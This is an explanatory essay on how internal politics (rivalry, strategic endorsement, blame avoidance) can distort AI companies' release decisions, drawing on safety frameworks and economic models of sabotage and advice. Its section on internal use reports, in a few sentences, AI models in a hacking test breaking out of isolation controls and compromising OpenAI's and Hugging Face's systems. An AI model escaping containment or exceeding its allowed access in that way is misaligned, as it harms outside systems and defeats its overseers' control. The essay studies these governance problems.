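# Internal politics in AI release decisions: rivalry, strategic endorsement and blame avoidance

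## How AI companies decide on a release, and where internal politics comes in

Companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, release new AI models several times a year. Before each launch, employees have to decide whether the model is safe enough. A release decision is the choice to make a model or feature available, to the public or to the company's own staff, or to delay or withhold it. The employees who make these decisions have promotions to win, rivals on other teams and reputations to protect, and any of these can distort their judgment. Internal politics means action inside an organization that aims to gain power or credit, or to escape blame, rather than to get the decision right.

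Many leading developers publish rules for these decisions in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what must be in place before anyone uses the model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on the idea. The frameworks describe how a release is supposed to go, but actual releases may not follow them.

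### One model, from training to launch

The chain of decisions behind a release is easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but the basic steps are still a good guide.

OpenAI's staff first run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, the company has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached one of two danger levels, "High" or "Critical". A model at High significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely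 injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It needs safeguards before launch. A model at Critical brings a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", in which experts attack the model by hand or run a laboratory study.

Staff then write up the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. Someone has to choose which observations to include. The Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, what protections exist against it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

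Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes. It advises the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, who makes the final decision and may do so without waiting for the group. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Under OpenAI's *update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee therefore first learns about a model from the people whose decision it reviews, though it can demand further reports.

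A release gate is a point in this chain that a model may not pass until a named person or body approves. Anthropic has similar gates in a different order. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for flaws in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide, and afterwards share the report, the criticism and their decision with the board and a separate body of trustees. The company writes these reports every three to six months, not for each model, though a significantly more capable model needs its own analysis. The public gets an edited version of the report, plus a "system card" at launch that describes the tests and their results.

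### Who takes part, and what they stand to gain

Companies seldom publish how they promote or reward the people involved, so most of what follows is inference from the jobs themselves.

The researchers who trained the model want it released because a launch turns months of unseen work into a public achievement, and a delay may let another team launch first. Product managers also want it released, on the date they promised customers. A delay would certainly hurt them this quarter, while an accident might never happen, or might happen after they have changed jobs.

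Safety staff face nearly the reverse incentives. If they delay a launch and prevent an accident, nobody can see that they did, but if they approve a launch and an accident follows, their names are on the report. That should make them cautious, but they also depend on management for their computing budget and their next post, and they may own shares. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness, whose duties include running capability tests and setting risk thresholds. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the pay as $550,000 a year plus equity. Whoever took the job would own part of a company that profits when a model clears the threshold, though a catastrophe would also hurt the value of the shares.

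Lawyers get little credit for a launch, but an accident causes them a lot of trouble if the release decision was poorly documented. Policy staff, who deal with governments, would have to explain the accident in public. A delay causes them less trouble, unless officials or partners have been expecting the model. Some of these people also help write the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists the general counsel and the heads of compliance, information security and preparedness among those who may propose changes to it.

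A reorganization can also change who runs the tests and whom the testers report to, even if the text of the framework stays the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, along with the company's reply that the team remains.

### Internal use is a release too

A model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test of models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned down. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, as well as those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened in a test rather than in everyday use by staff, but it shows that a model kept inside a company can still affect systems outside it.

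Companies have started to treat internal use of a model as something that needs approval. OpenAI applies its framework to significant AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) even if only its staff will use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. The first approval may come even earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

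Internal politics can influence these early decisions more easily because there is no launch day and outsiders may hear nothing for weeks. The colleagues who review the model may also want it for their own work.

### Sabotage, strategic endorsement and blame avoidance

Three kinds of behaviour matter most here. The examples are invented.

Sabotage means reducing a colleague's chance of success by withholding help, misreporting their work or obstructing it. For example, an engineer might notice that a rival team has tested its safeguards on an outdated version of the model, but say nothing until the final review, when fixing the mistake would make that team miss its launch date.

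(AI companies also use the word for something else. Anthropic (2025) published a "sabotage risk report" about harmful actions that an AI model might take. Here the saboteurs are people.)

Strategic endorsement means supporting a colleague's project to protect or improve one's own standing, whatever one thinks of the project. For example, a research manager who has read the test results for a new coding agent might privately think it needs another month, but tell the advisory group it is ready because the chief executive loves it.

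Blame avoidance is choosing actions, words or procedures so that someone else will appear responsible if something fails. For example, a safety lead might suspect that the model's filter for questions about weapons is too weak, but not want to be the person who stopped the launch. The lead signs off "subject to legal review", so that the lawyers will appear responsible if the filter fails.

Internal politics doesn't always favour launching. The engineer's trick delays a release, and a lawyer who fears blame can hold up a safe model for weeks. Politics wrongly makes the decision depend on what the people involved have to lose.

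### Why the minutes look the same

If the research manager's endorsement persuades the group, the minutes will record that the group read the reports, discussed the remaining risk and recommended deployment, whether or not the manager was sincere. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. This is useful, but the reasoning on file is what people chose to state, and someone who endorses a project to advance their career will take care to state good reasons.

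Good reasons for or against a release are easy to find, because the evidence rarely settles the question. Under its governance framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence, including how far to trust the tests. Two competent people can therefore defend opposite conclusions from the same scores, and a competent person with a motive can defend whichever one they prefer.

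Objections have the opposite problem. OpenAI asks its advisory group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is reasonable, but it means that a member who wants a deep dive has to justify the disruption. Colleagues who were counting on the launch may suspect the member of protecting their own influence, and sometimes they will be right. The engineer in the example above had a valid point about the outdated test, but colleagues can't tell whether someone noticed a problem that morning or saved it for the worst moment.

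A release decision is hard to judge by its outcome. If the company delays and there is no accident, the delay may have prevented one or been unnecessary. People who approve a launch look wise if no accident follows, even if they were lucky.

### Other explanations for a bad release

When a company releases a model that it should have held back, internal politics is one of four possible causes, and each would leave different evidence.

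Competition between companies is the obvious explanation for a rushed release besides internal politics. Anthropic says in its own policy that if one developer pauses for safety and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company can therefore launch too early without any internal scheming, even when everyone is worried and agrees on the decision. If competition is the cause, people should give the same reason in private as in the meeting, and all projects that face the same rival should be rushed. Politics should have more uneven effects, with a favoured team's model passing on evidence that would have stopped a weaker team's. Competition should also appear in written records. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the report must analyse those competitors, and the board and the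 trustees must explicitly approve it. OpenAI says that it will publicly acknowledge any loosening of its safeguards in response to a competitor's release.

A company can also release a model quickly without making it less safe. In June 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had set its filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The disadvantage for users was that the filters would catch some harmless requests. The filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, including cases where they were right to do so.

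Reviewers may also disagree honestly about a release, because the science of testing models is young, as the companies admit. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, for the ability to do AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports similar uncertainty about weapons. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Reasonable people will sometimes get such calls wrong. If that is all that happened, reviewers' private views should match their recorded votes, their positions should change when the test results change, and outsiders with no stake in the launch should split in much the same way.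 If politics is involved, what reviewers tell the committee differs from what they tell their friends, and the difference tends to favour whoever controls their careers. Outside reviews allow part of this comparison. Anthropic published reviews by an internal team and by METR, an independent evaluator, with its 2025 report.

The last possible explanation is ignorance. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. That may well be true, but it is also convenient for any company to say, since nobody in particular is to blame for an error of foresight. Dated records from before the event would settle the question. If no one had a warning, ignorance explains the failure. If someone softened or withheld a warning to protect a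 career, that is politics. Warnings can also get lost by accident, so a warning's failure to reach decision-makers proves little by itself. The hard case is a test that nobody ran, because people can deliberately avoid finding out. One then has to ask who turned the test down and how a bad result would have hurt them.

These causes also mix. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists organizational failure and competitive deployment as distinct routes to catastrophe that can interact. A release review is a likely place for them to do so, since a close race raises the personal risk of objecting. Evidence of competition therefore does not rule out internal politics, or vice versa.

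### The case for politics

Staff who bargain and organize may make a company's decisions safer. A safety researcher might line up allies before a meeting, or support one launch in exchange for a stronger filter on the next. Careerists use the same methods, but the researcher is using them to get the decision right. By the definition above, this is not internal politics, though nobody could tell the difference just by seeing who sides with whom.

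There is some evidence that internal pressure affects these decisions. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) draws on about 160 academic papers, industry reports and other sources to classify the reasons organizations abandon AI systems. The reasons include ethical concerns, resistance from employees, changing priorities and weak sponsorship from leaders. Anthropic counts on its staff to apply pressure. It shares the unredacted version of each risk report with at least 200 employees and notes that they can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. It also publishes safety goals, partly to force through work that can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. The people doing that work can cite the goals when they ask for resources.

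Self-interest can also help. A lawyer who demands one more test purely to stay out of trouble still gets the test run, and a company that eliminated every private motive might lose some of its safeguards. But the same pressures don't act only on dangerous projects. A project without a powerful sponsor can be abandoned whether it is dangerous or merely unfashionable. Chappidi and Singh studied AI projects of all kinds, most of them nothing like a frontier model, and they treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself.

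## Models of rivalry: when a colleague sabotages a project and when a colleague supports it

A project needs sponsors, but the people best placed to sponsor it are often competing with the person who proposed it. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have used mathematical models to work out what a self-interested colleague would do in that position. They developed these models for ordinary firms and governments, not AI companies, and have little workplace data to test them against because people rarely record their own sabotage.

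### A bigger prize brings more sabotage

Many firms fill senior posts through a kind of contest between two managers, in which the one who looks better gets the job and its pay. The bigger the gap between the winner's pay and the loser's, the harder both will work. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, pointed out that a bigger gap also makes it more tempting for a manager to win by making the other do worse. He concluded that it is efficient to narrow pay gaps somewhat among people whom a firm compares with one another.

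Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate the argument in a few equations. Each worker's measured output is

output = own effort − the colleague's sabotage + luck

and the worker with the higher output wins. A self-interested worker keeps adding sabotage until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in:

(winner's pay − loser's pay) × (gain in the chance of winning from a little more sabotage) = cost of a little more sabotage

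The cost includes the risk of punishment and the trouble of hiding the act. The condition for effort is the same, with "effort" in place of "sabotage". The pay gap multiplies the left-hand side of both conditions, so a firm that widens the gap to get more effort also gets more sabotage.

How far the firm should flatten pay depends on how much sabotage costs relative to effort. Suppose, as Tachibanaki and Takeuchi do, that costs rise with the square of effort and of sabotage, and let a given amount of sabotage cost α times as much as the same amount of effort. Each worker then commits 1/α units of sabotage for every unit of effort. If the firm maximizes output minus these costs, its best pay gap is (α − 1)/(α + 1) of the gap it would choose if sabotage were impossible. That fraction is 60% when sabotage costs four times as much as effort and a third when it costs twice as much. When the two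 cost the same, the workers destroy as much as they produce, so the firm should drop the contest.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi use "hawks" to mean people who find sabotage easier than work. In their model, a hawk's sabotage exactly cancels the work of a more cooperative "dove" in the same contest. They also compared hawks and pay across five large Japanese firms, using survey data on 1,861 white-collar employees. Among employees in their thirties, firms with more hawks had flatter pay (a correlation of −0.51), but among those in their forties, firms with more hawks had less flat pay (0.71). They conclude that firms flatten pay for younger employees to prevent sabotage, but with so few firms, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

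The basic link between prizes and sabotage has better support. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, cites a 1998 survey of Australian manufacturing by Drago and Garvey, in which workers were less willing to help each other when promotion brought larger gains. In a laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009), effort and sabotage both rose with the wage gap. The link may not be universal, though. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in a longer survey also titled *Sabotage in Contests*, note a model by Chen in which sabotage does not depend on the gap, but only under very restrictive assumptions. Flatter pay reduces honest effort as well as sabotage, so it is worthwhile only where sabotage is a serious problem.

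Microsoft may have been such a place under its former chief executive Steve Ballmer, when it ranked employees against one another. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an account in which those at the top got bonuses and promotions, and those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. A Microsoft engineer reported that "people responsible for features will openly sabotage other people's ...", mostly by keeping information from them.

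In contests with more than two people, the target of sabotage is usually the ablest rival, who poses the greatest threat. Talented people may therefore stay out of the contest or avoid taking an early lead. When there are many contestants, each has less reason to sabotage the favourite, because the saboteur alone takes the risk while all the favourite's rivals benefit. By this logic, an AI company with two obvious candidates to succeed the chief executive should worry more about sabotage than one with eight.

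Lazear's remedy is hard to apply at that level because, although a company can narrow a pay gap, only one person can run its flagship product. Amegashie mentions other remedies from Lazear's work, such as hiring from outside, since employees can't easily sabotage a candidate who doesn't work there yet. Before its break-up, the telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries, because rivals at head office seemed to sabotage each other more.

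### Napoleon goes to Egypt

People often support their rivals' projects, sometimes because of the rivalry. Lazear's model does not explain this, because in it a rival never has a reason to help.

In 1797 General Napoleon Bonaparte lobbied the Directory, the committee that governed France, to let him invade Egypt. The Directors had good reason to fear him. They were unpopular, and he had just won a campaign in Italy with very little help from them. He asked for nearly 25,000 infantry, 3,000 horses and 1,500 artillerymen, and they agreed. Egypt would be useful in the war against Britain, but the historian Andrew Roberts sees a second attraction: Napoleon might "return after a defeat with his reputation satisfyingly tarnished". (He returned in 1799 and overthrew them.)

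Delgado-Vega and Shaver (2025) use this story in *A Model of Selection and Policy Concerns* to introduce a model of when such support makes sense. The model has a proposer ("she"), a rival ("he") and a committee.

The proposer is either strong or weak, and nobody knows which. The committee has a rating for her, which is the probability that she is strong, and another for the rival. The game then runs as follows:

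1. The proposer announces a project.
2. The rival publicly chooses to help it or to sabotage it. Neither costs him anything.
3. The project succeeds or fails. Success is more likely if she is strong and if he helps.
4. The committee sees what he did and how the project went, and revises its rating of her. It then gives a prize, such as the leadership of the organization, to whichever of the two has the higher rating. If they are level, she keeps her place.

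The prize is the job, which is worth b. Each colleague also gets φ if the project succeeds and nothing from it if it fails. Delgado-Vega and Shaver assume that b is greater than φ, so both colleagues care more about the job than about the project. In their model φ can be negative, in which case success would leave both colleagues worse off.

The central assumption is that the committee learns more about the proposer when her project fails despite the rival's help than when it fails after sabotage, because she has one excuse fewer. She also deserves more credit for succeeding despite sabotage than for succeeding with help. Whether the project succeeds or fails, help therefore leaves her with a lower final rating than sabotage would. But help also makes success more likely, which raises her rating, so the rival has to weigh the two effects.

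The assumption fails if a strong proposer can achieve almost nothing without help. Success with help would then be better evidence of her strength than success without it, so a rival could no longer take some of the credit by helping.

### A release with a rival's help

Suppose the head of product at an AI company proposes to release a new coding agent. She needs engineers from another executive, who can send his best people or his worst. The board will soon put one of the two in charge of a larger division. This case is invented, but the numbers come from an illustration by Delgado-Vega and Shaver. The chance that the release succeeds is

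f = v + m·h + r·θ

A weak product head succeeds after sabotage with probability v = 1/20. The executive's help adds m = 1/3 to that chance (h = 1 if he helps, 0 if not), and her being strong adds r = 6/25 (θ = 1 if strong, 0 if weak).

With a colleague's help, a strong product head succeeds 62% of the time and a weak one 38%. If the colleague sabotages the project, these rates fall to 29% and 5%. The board initially gives the product head a rating of 0.50, so it expects the release to succeed 50% of the time with the colleague's help and 17% of the time after sabotage.

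The board updates its rating of her with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. When he helps, a strong head's release fails 38% of the time and a weak head's fails 62% of the time. The board initially thought she was equally likely to be either, so if he helps and the release fails, its rating for her drops to 0.38. The other three cases work the same way.

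| | With his help | After his sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The release fails | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| The release succeeds | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The executive's best choice depends on where his own rating falls among these four numbers. Suppose he wants the release to succeed but wants the job more.

| His rating | When he gets the job | His chance if he helps | His chance if he sabotages | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
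| 0.40 | Only if the release fails with his help | 50% | 0% | Helps |
| 0.50 | If the release fails, with or without his help | 50% | 83% | Sabotages |
| 0.70 | Unless the release succeeds without his help | 100% | 83% | Helps |

An executive with a rating of 0.50 is in the situation Lazear described. Any failure gives him the job, so he makes failure more likely.

With a rating of 0.40, the colleague also needs the release to fail. But if he caused the failure, the board would make allowances for the product head, rate her at 0.43 and keep her. So he has to give her real help, which cuts the chance of failure from 83% to 50%, and hope she fails anyway, as the Directors did with Napoleon.

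His rating of 0.70 already puts him ahead of her, and she could overtake him only by succeeding alone, which he prevents by helping her.

### How much a rival will put up with

Delgado-Vega and Shaver's first main result, Proposition 1, gives the exact conditions. F₁ is the overall chance of success with the rival's help, and F₀ is the chance after sabotage (0.50 and 0.17 in the example). The cut-off ratings below also come from the example.

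- If his rating is below 0.38 or above 0.85, the release cannot change who gets the job. He helps if φ is zero or more.
- Between 0.38 and 0.43, he helps if φ is at least −b(1 − F₁)/(F₁ − F₀).
- Between 0.43 and 0.62, he sabotages.
- Between 0.62 and 0.85, he helps if φ is at least −b·F₀/(F₁ − F₀).

Both thresholds are negative, so an ambitious rival will sometimes help a project that he would rather see fail. If the job is worth b = 1/2, the executive with a rating of 0.40 helps as long as φ is above about −0.75, so he can back a release whose success would hurt him more than the job would benefit him. At that threshold, his help raises the chance of success by a third, for an expected loss of about 0.25, and gives him a 50% chance of a job worth 0.5, for an expected gain of about the same size. For the executive with a rating of 0.70, the threshold is about −0.26.

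A bigger prize lowers both thresholds further, which makes these two rivals more willing to help. In Lazear's model, a bigger prize leads to more sabotage. Both results can hold in the same company, because rivals with nearly equal ratings sabotage and those further apart help. A company that increases the reward for promotion could therefore get more obstruction from some executives and more insincere support from others.

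The blame-shifting rival is a minor case in this example. He exists only at ratings between 0.38 and 0.43, and no board rates its executives that precisely. The range for sharing credit is much wider, from 0.62 to 0.85. Different numbers would change these ranges, but with the ones used here, an executive who helps for the sake of his career is more likely to be a favourite protecting his lead than an underdog hoping for a disaster.

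The model also assumes that the rival affects the project only through his help. In a version where the rival's own quality also affects the outcome, Delgado-Vega and Shaver found that both motives for helping persist for some values of that effect but not all.

### Ambitious rivals ask for less

So far the two have wanted the same release. Delgado-Vega and Shaver also study what happens when they disagree about its content. Suppose the product head wants to launch at once with few restrictions, and the other executive wants a slower launch with more. Put the possible plans on a scale from 0, his favourite, to 1.6, hers. If the release succeeds, each step up the scale adds to her payoff and takes the same amount from his. (Both φ and b are 1/2 here, as in the paper's illustration.)

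She can have her favourite plan and put up with his sabotage, or she can make concessions to win his help. If his rating is so low that he has no chance of the job, she has to move her plan down to 0.5 to get his help. If his rating is 0.40, she only has to move it down to about 1.25, because he also has a career reason to help.

She gives up less when career prospects motivate her colleague to help than when she has to win his support with concessions. Once she has announced a compromise, he benefits from it if the release succeeds, even if he tried to sabotage it, but he gets his chance at the job only if he helps.

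As a result, she does best with a mediocre rival. Her expected payoff is about 1.00 with a rival who has no chance of the job and 1.13 with the rival at 0.40, even though he replaces her about half the time. It falls to 0.44 with a close rival, because no concession would win his help. Delgado-Vega and Shaver suggest that this may be one reason leaders pick mediocre deputies. They mention the retailer Home Depot, which pushed out its chief executive Robert Nardelli in 2007 and replaced him with Frank Blake, a protégé who had helped carry out his strategy. Blake's rise fits the model, but loyal deputies succeed their bosses for many other reasons.

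In a release review, the "concessions" could be safeguards. A reviewer who hopes to get the product head's job might then approve a launch with fewer safeguards than a reviewer without that ambition would, and so seem more cooperative, even if both hold the same views on safety.

### What a signature adds

In the model, a colleague's help triples a project's chance of success. An executive who lends engineers or computing power to a release may well have a similar effect, but one who only signs a form may have none.

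If the board knows that a signature adds little, the blame-shifting motive nearly disappears. Suppose the rival's help raised the chance of success by only 1/20 instead of 1/3. The product head's rating would then be 0.423 after a failure with the rival's help, compared with 0.428 after sabotage. Only a rival whose own rating fell between those two numbers would help in order to shift the blame, and in practice no rival's would.

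A board that overrates signatures is in more danger. Suppose an executive with a rating of 0.40 endorses the release at the meeting and then sends his worst engineers. The release fails 83% of the time, and when it does, the board thinks he did all he could, blames the product head and gives the executive the job. Real help would have given him a 50% chance of getting it. Public endorsement and private neglect therefore serve him better than either honest help or open sabotage, at least until the board realizes what he is doing.

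Signing off also differs from lending engineers because it reflects on the executive's own judgment. In the model his rating never changes, so help can only shift blame to the proposer. That is a fair description if he lent her his best people and she failed, since he gave her everything she asked for. But if he vouched for the safety of an AI system that then caused an accident, people will question his judgment as well as hers. An executive worried about blame should therefore lend resources freely but be careful about endorsing a colleague's project.

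### When the board can't see who helped

When Delgado-Vega and Shaver tested their result by hiding the rival's choice from the committee, the rival no longer had a career motive to help. The test covered a case where both sides want the project to succeed (φ above zero) and agree on its content.

This happens because the committee sees only the outcome, so it can no longer treat a failure with help differently from a failure after sabotage. Failure can't improve the product head's reputation and success can't damage it, so a rival who helps can only reduce his own chance of the job. He helps only if he wants the release to succeed.

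The executive with a rating of 0.40 can't settle on always helping or always sabotaging. If the board expected him to help, it would give him the product head's job after any failure, so he would do better to sabotage. If it expected sabotage, it would keep the product head whatever happened, so he might as well help. In the only stable outcome, he helps some of the time, and the board replaces her after some failures but not others.

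There are three stable outcomes for the executive with a rating of 0.70. If the board expects him to help, a success isn't enough to put his colleague ahead of him, so his job is safe and he helps because he likes the project. If the board expects sabotage, a success would impress the board enough to put her ahead and he would lose his job, so he sabotages the project. The third outcome is a mixture of the two. The same executive might therefore help at one company and sabotage at another because their boards expect different things of him, and each board's expectation would turn out to be correct.

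Real reviews lie in between. Minutes may record who approved a release, but they won't show whose engineers answered emails promptly. A secret ballot would hide the approval as well. That would remove the career reason to fake support, but it could also protect someone who wants to obstruct the release.

### Rivals who can stop a release

The model leaves out the option of stopping the project, which matters a great deal in a safety review. A sabotaged release still goes ahead and succeeds 17% of the time. If a reviewer blocks a release, it is never tried, so the board learns nothing from it about the person who proposed it.

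Hirsch and Kastellec (2019), in *A Theory of Policy Sabotage*, study a similar problem in politics. In their model, a saboteur can make a politician's policy certain to fail, and voters can see the sabotage. Voters in a sense ignore the failure, but they also never find out whether the policy would have worked. Sabotage is therefore most useful against a somewhat unpopular politician, whom voters are inclined to replace but would keep after a success.

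In the model, sabotage can improve a politician's reputation when the saboteur knows how good the politician is and the voters don't. The saboteur is then more likely to sabotage a somewhat unpopular politician who is good than one who is bad, and the voters understand this. Sabotage can still be worthwhile if a successful project would have improved the politician's reputation even more. With very popular politicians, the saboteur may instead always sabotage the bad ones and only sometimes the good ones, so that sabotage is a sign of low quality.

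Safety reviewers often know more about a model than the board does, so the board can also learn something about the model when they block its release. Directors who see an executive stop a rival's release may wonder whether the release was dangerous or was blocked because it looked promising. Hirsch and Kastellec's two patterns suggest that directors should also ask how secure the rival's position was beforehand.

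The model differs most from a real release in that it leaves out outsiders, such as customers whose data the coding agent leaks or people harmed by a criminal it helps. Help therefore looks good in the model and sabotage looks bad. In a real safety review, however, an insincere endorsement may lead to the release of a dangerous agent, and a jealous rival who holds it back may protect the public. Chowdhury and Gürtler similarly note that a political candidate who exposes an opponent's lies intends to damage the opponent but still does voters a service.

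### Gambling on a colleague's failure

A rival can also step aside and let the proposer fail. *Let presidents fail* (Kang, 2022) applies this idea to Congress, describing its deference to presidents as "gambling on failure".

The executive with a rating of 0.40 is also gambling on failure, but to do so he has to improve the product head's odds. An executive who merely defers avoids that effort and does nothing for the project. But if the product head then fails, she can say that he never supported her. She has an excuse if the project needed his engineers, but if it needed only his permission, which he gave, she is responsible for the failure.

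Supporters can even avoid leaving a record of their support. According to an analysis of presidents' war powers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, presidents tend to order limited uses of force without a vote but with informal support from Congress. Lawmakers get the intervention they wanted and avoid responsibility for it. For major wars, presidents have publicly insisted that they didn't need authorization while privately considering it politically impossible to go to war without it.

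A product head should be wary of support that nobody will put in writing. If several executives privately tell her they support the launch but none will sign, they may expect trouble or simply see no benefit in signing. Either way, she will have nobody on record backing her if the launch goes wrong.

### Who endorses what

Taken together, these models suggest which people will support which releases.

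In models of rivalry, colleagues with nearly equal standing obstruct each other, mostly in ways that are hard to trace, such as replying slowly or assigning second-rate staff. A product head is therefore more likely to get honest help from people far behind or far ahead of her, whose careers don't depend on the outcome. But they will judge a release by what it is worth to them, which is different from judging whether it is safe for the public.

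Underdogs should prefer risky projects. In the formula for the blame-shifting rival, the career gain from helping is b(1 − F₁), the value of the job times the chance that the release fails even with his help, so he gains more when that chance is higher. If he supports a release that most of his colleagues consider reckless, he may be hoping that it fails.

Favourites should prefer projects that would probably succeed without them, because their career gain is b·F₀, the value of the job (b) times the chance that the proposer would have succeeded alone (F₀). They are likely to join late, when the test results look good, and to publicise their support.

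In *Dynamic Policy Sabotage* (2022), a model of politics by Gieczewski and Li, opponents turn to sabotage as the next election approaches. Politicians respond by dropping unpopular proposals and saving very popular ones for the end of their term, when nobody sabotages them. If promotions work like elections, executives should shelve controversial releases as a succession decision approaches and put forward very popular ones. The controversial releases could include cautious ones with safeguards that customers find annoying.

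These models would be hard for outsiders to test, because minutes don't show motives and anyone who knows how a release turned out can invent a motive to fit. A fair test would need a record of how the company viewed its executives before the decision, such as a succession plan. Researchers could then check whether the executives' support for releases followed the safety evidence or changed with their chances of promotion.

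## Models of advice: why reviewers agree, stay silent or favour what looks good

A release committee can get bad advice even when its members don't want each other's jobs. Reviewers also want to please their boss, get their projects approved and look competent. Economists have modelled how each aim changes what people report. These models, like those of rivalry, are about ordinary firms and public committees, so the AI examples below are invented.

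### Guessing the boss's guess

The head of safety at an AI company wants to know how often attackers can get past a new model's filter. She has a rough impression from trying the model herself and asks a tester for a careful estimate. She can't see how hard he works, and nobody will learn the true figure before his next pay review.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that a boss in this position has to pay the employee more the closer his estimate comes to her own. This tends to reward effort, because both are estimating the same number and a tester who works hard will usually come closer to her figure than one who makes something up.

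If he doesn't know her opinion, he does best to report his honest estimate, which is also his best guess at hers. The problem arises when he has some idea of what she thinks. If his tests suggest that 8% of attacks succeed, but he has heard her say "about 2%", he will earn the most by reporting a number near 2%.

The economist Canice Prendergast's model in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows that the urge to conform comes from the firm's own need to make people work. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for more honesty. Bosses are also likely to make more decisions themselves, since a report that repeats their own opinion is of little use.

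In a safety review, this kind of conformity should be worst on questions that later events won't settle, such as whether the model could help someone build a rare weapon. The head of safety may never have anything better than her own guess to compare with the tester's figure. Conformity should be less of a problem when the tester is judging a filter that hackers will attack in the week after launch, because she can soon check the figure against the results of those attacks.

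### Sunflower management

A boss who can check some of the results may still hear too much agreement. *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting* (Boot, Milbourn and Thakor, 2002) studies a vice-president who has an idea for a project and asks an analyst to assess it. It compares the analyst, who tends to agree with the vice-president, to a sunflower turning towards the sun.

In their model, talented analysts always find out whether a project is good, and untalented ones sometimes get it wrong. Each analyst knows whether he is talented, but the vice-president doesn't. An analyst's pay depends on how likely she thinks it is that he is talented. She judges his talent when he makes his recommendation and again when an accepted project succeeds or fails. She never learns how a rejected project would have turned out.

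Boot and colleagues' formulas show how strong the pressure can be. Suppose a chief executive is 90% sure that a new AI model is safe, half of all analysts are talented, and the untalented ones are wrong a quarter of the time. If everyone reported honestly, talented analysts would object to 10% of such models and untalented ones to 30%, mostly because of false alarms. An objection would cut the chief executive's estimate of the probability that the analyst is talented from 50% to 25%, while an approval would raise it to 56%.

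An untalented analyst whose tests come out badly knows that they are unreliable and that the model is still 75% likely to be safe, in which case approving it will do him no harm. But he can't hide every bad result, because then only talented analysts would object, and an objection would prove talent. So he hides only some, approving the model despite a bad result about 59% of the time if he cares equally about the chief executive's two judgments. This raises the chance that a dangerous model gets through the review from 12.5% to 35%.

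A 75% chance of success might be good enough for an ordinary investment, but the chief executive would surely want to hear about a 25% chance that an AI model would help someone make a weapon.

Talented analysts always tell the truth in this model. Their tests are never wrong, so they know that a bad project would fail if they approved it, and that the failure would make them look untalented. Untalented analysts are also honest when the boss has no strong opinion, but they hide more bad results as she becomes more certain that a project is good. If she is pessimistic, they tell her that good projects are bad. Boot and colleagues' vice-president avoids the worst of this by deciding alone when her opinion is very strong, since the analyst's report wouldn't be worth its cost. A company whose safety framework requires a review can't do that, so it will hold reviews even when the boss's opinion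 is very strong, which is when untalented reviewers are least honest.

Reviewers who expect to stay in their jobs for years partly solve the problem. They are less willing to approve the vice-president's favourite project, since its failure would expose them later. But they are more willing to reject a project she dislikes, because nobody will find out whether it would have worked. A shortage of reviewers makes the problem worse. If they have time for only one of two projects, the vice-president will send them the one she already prefers, and if she likes it enough, weak reviewers will approve it too often.

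### The model that looks better

In both of these theories, the reviewer worries about how the boss will judge him. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that advice can go wrong without that worry. The adviser in its model agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best, but would always rather have some project than none.

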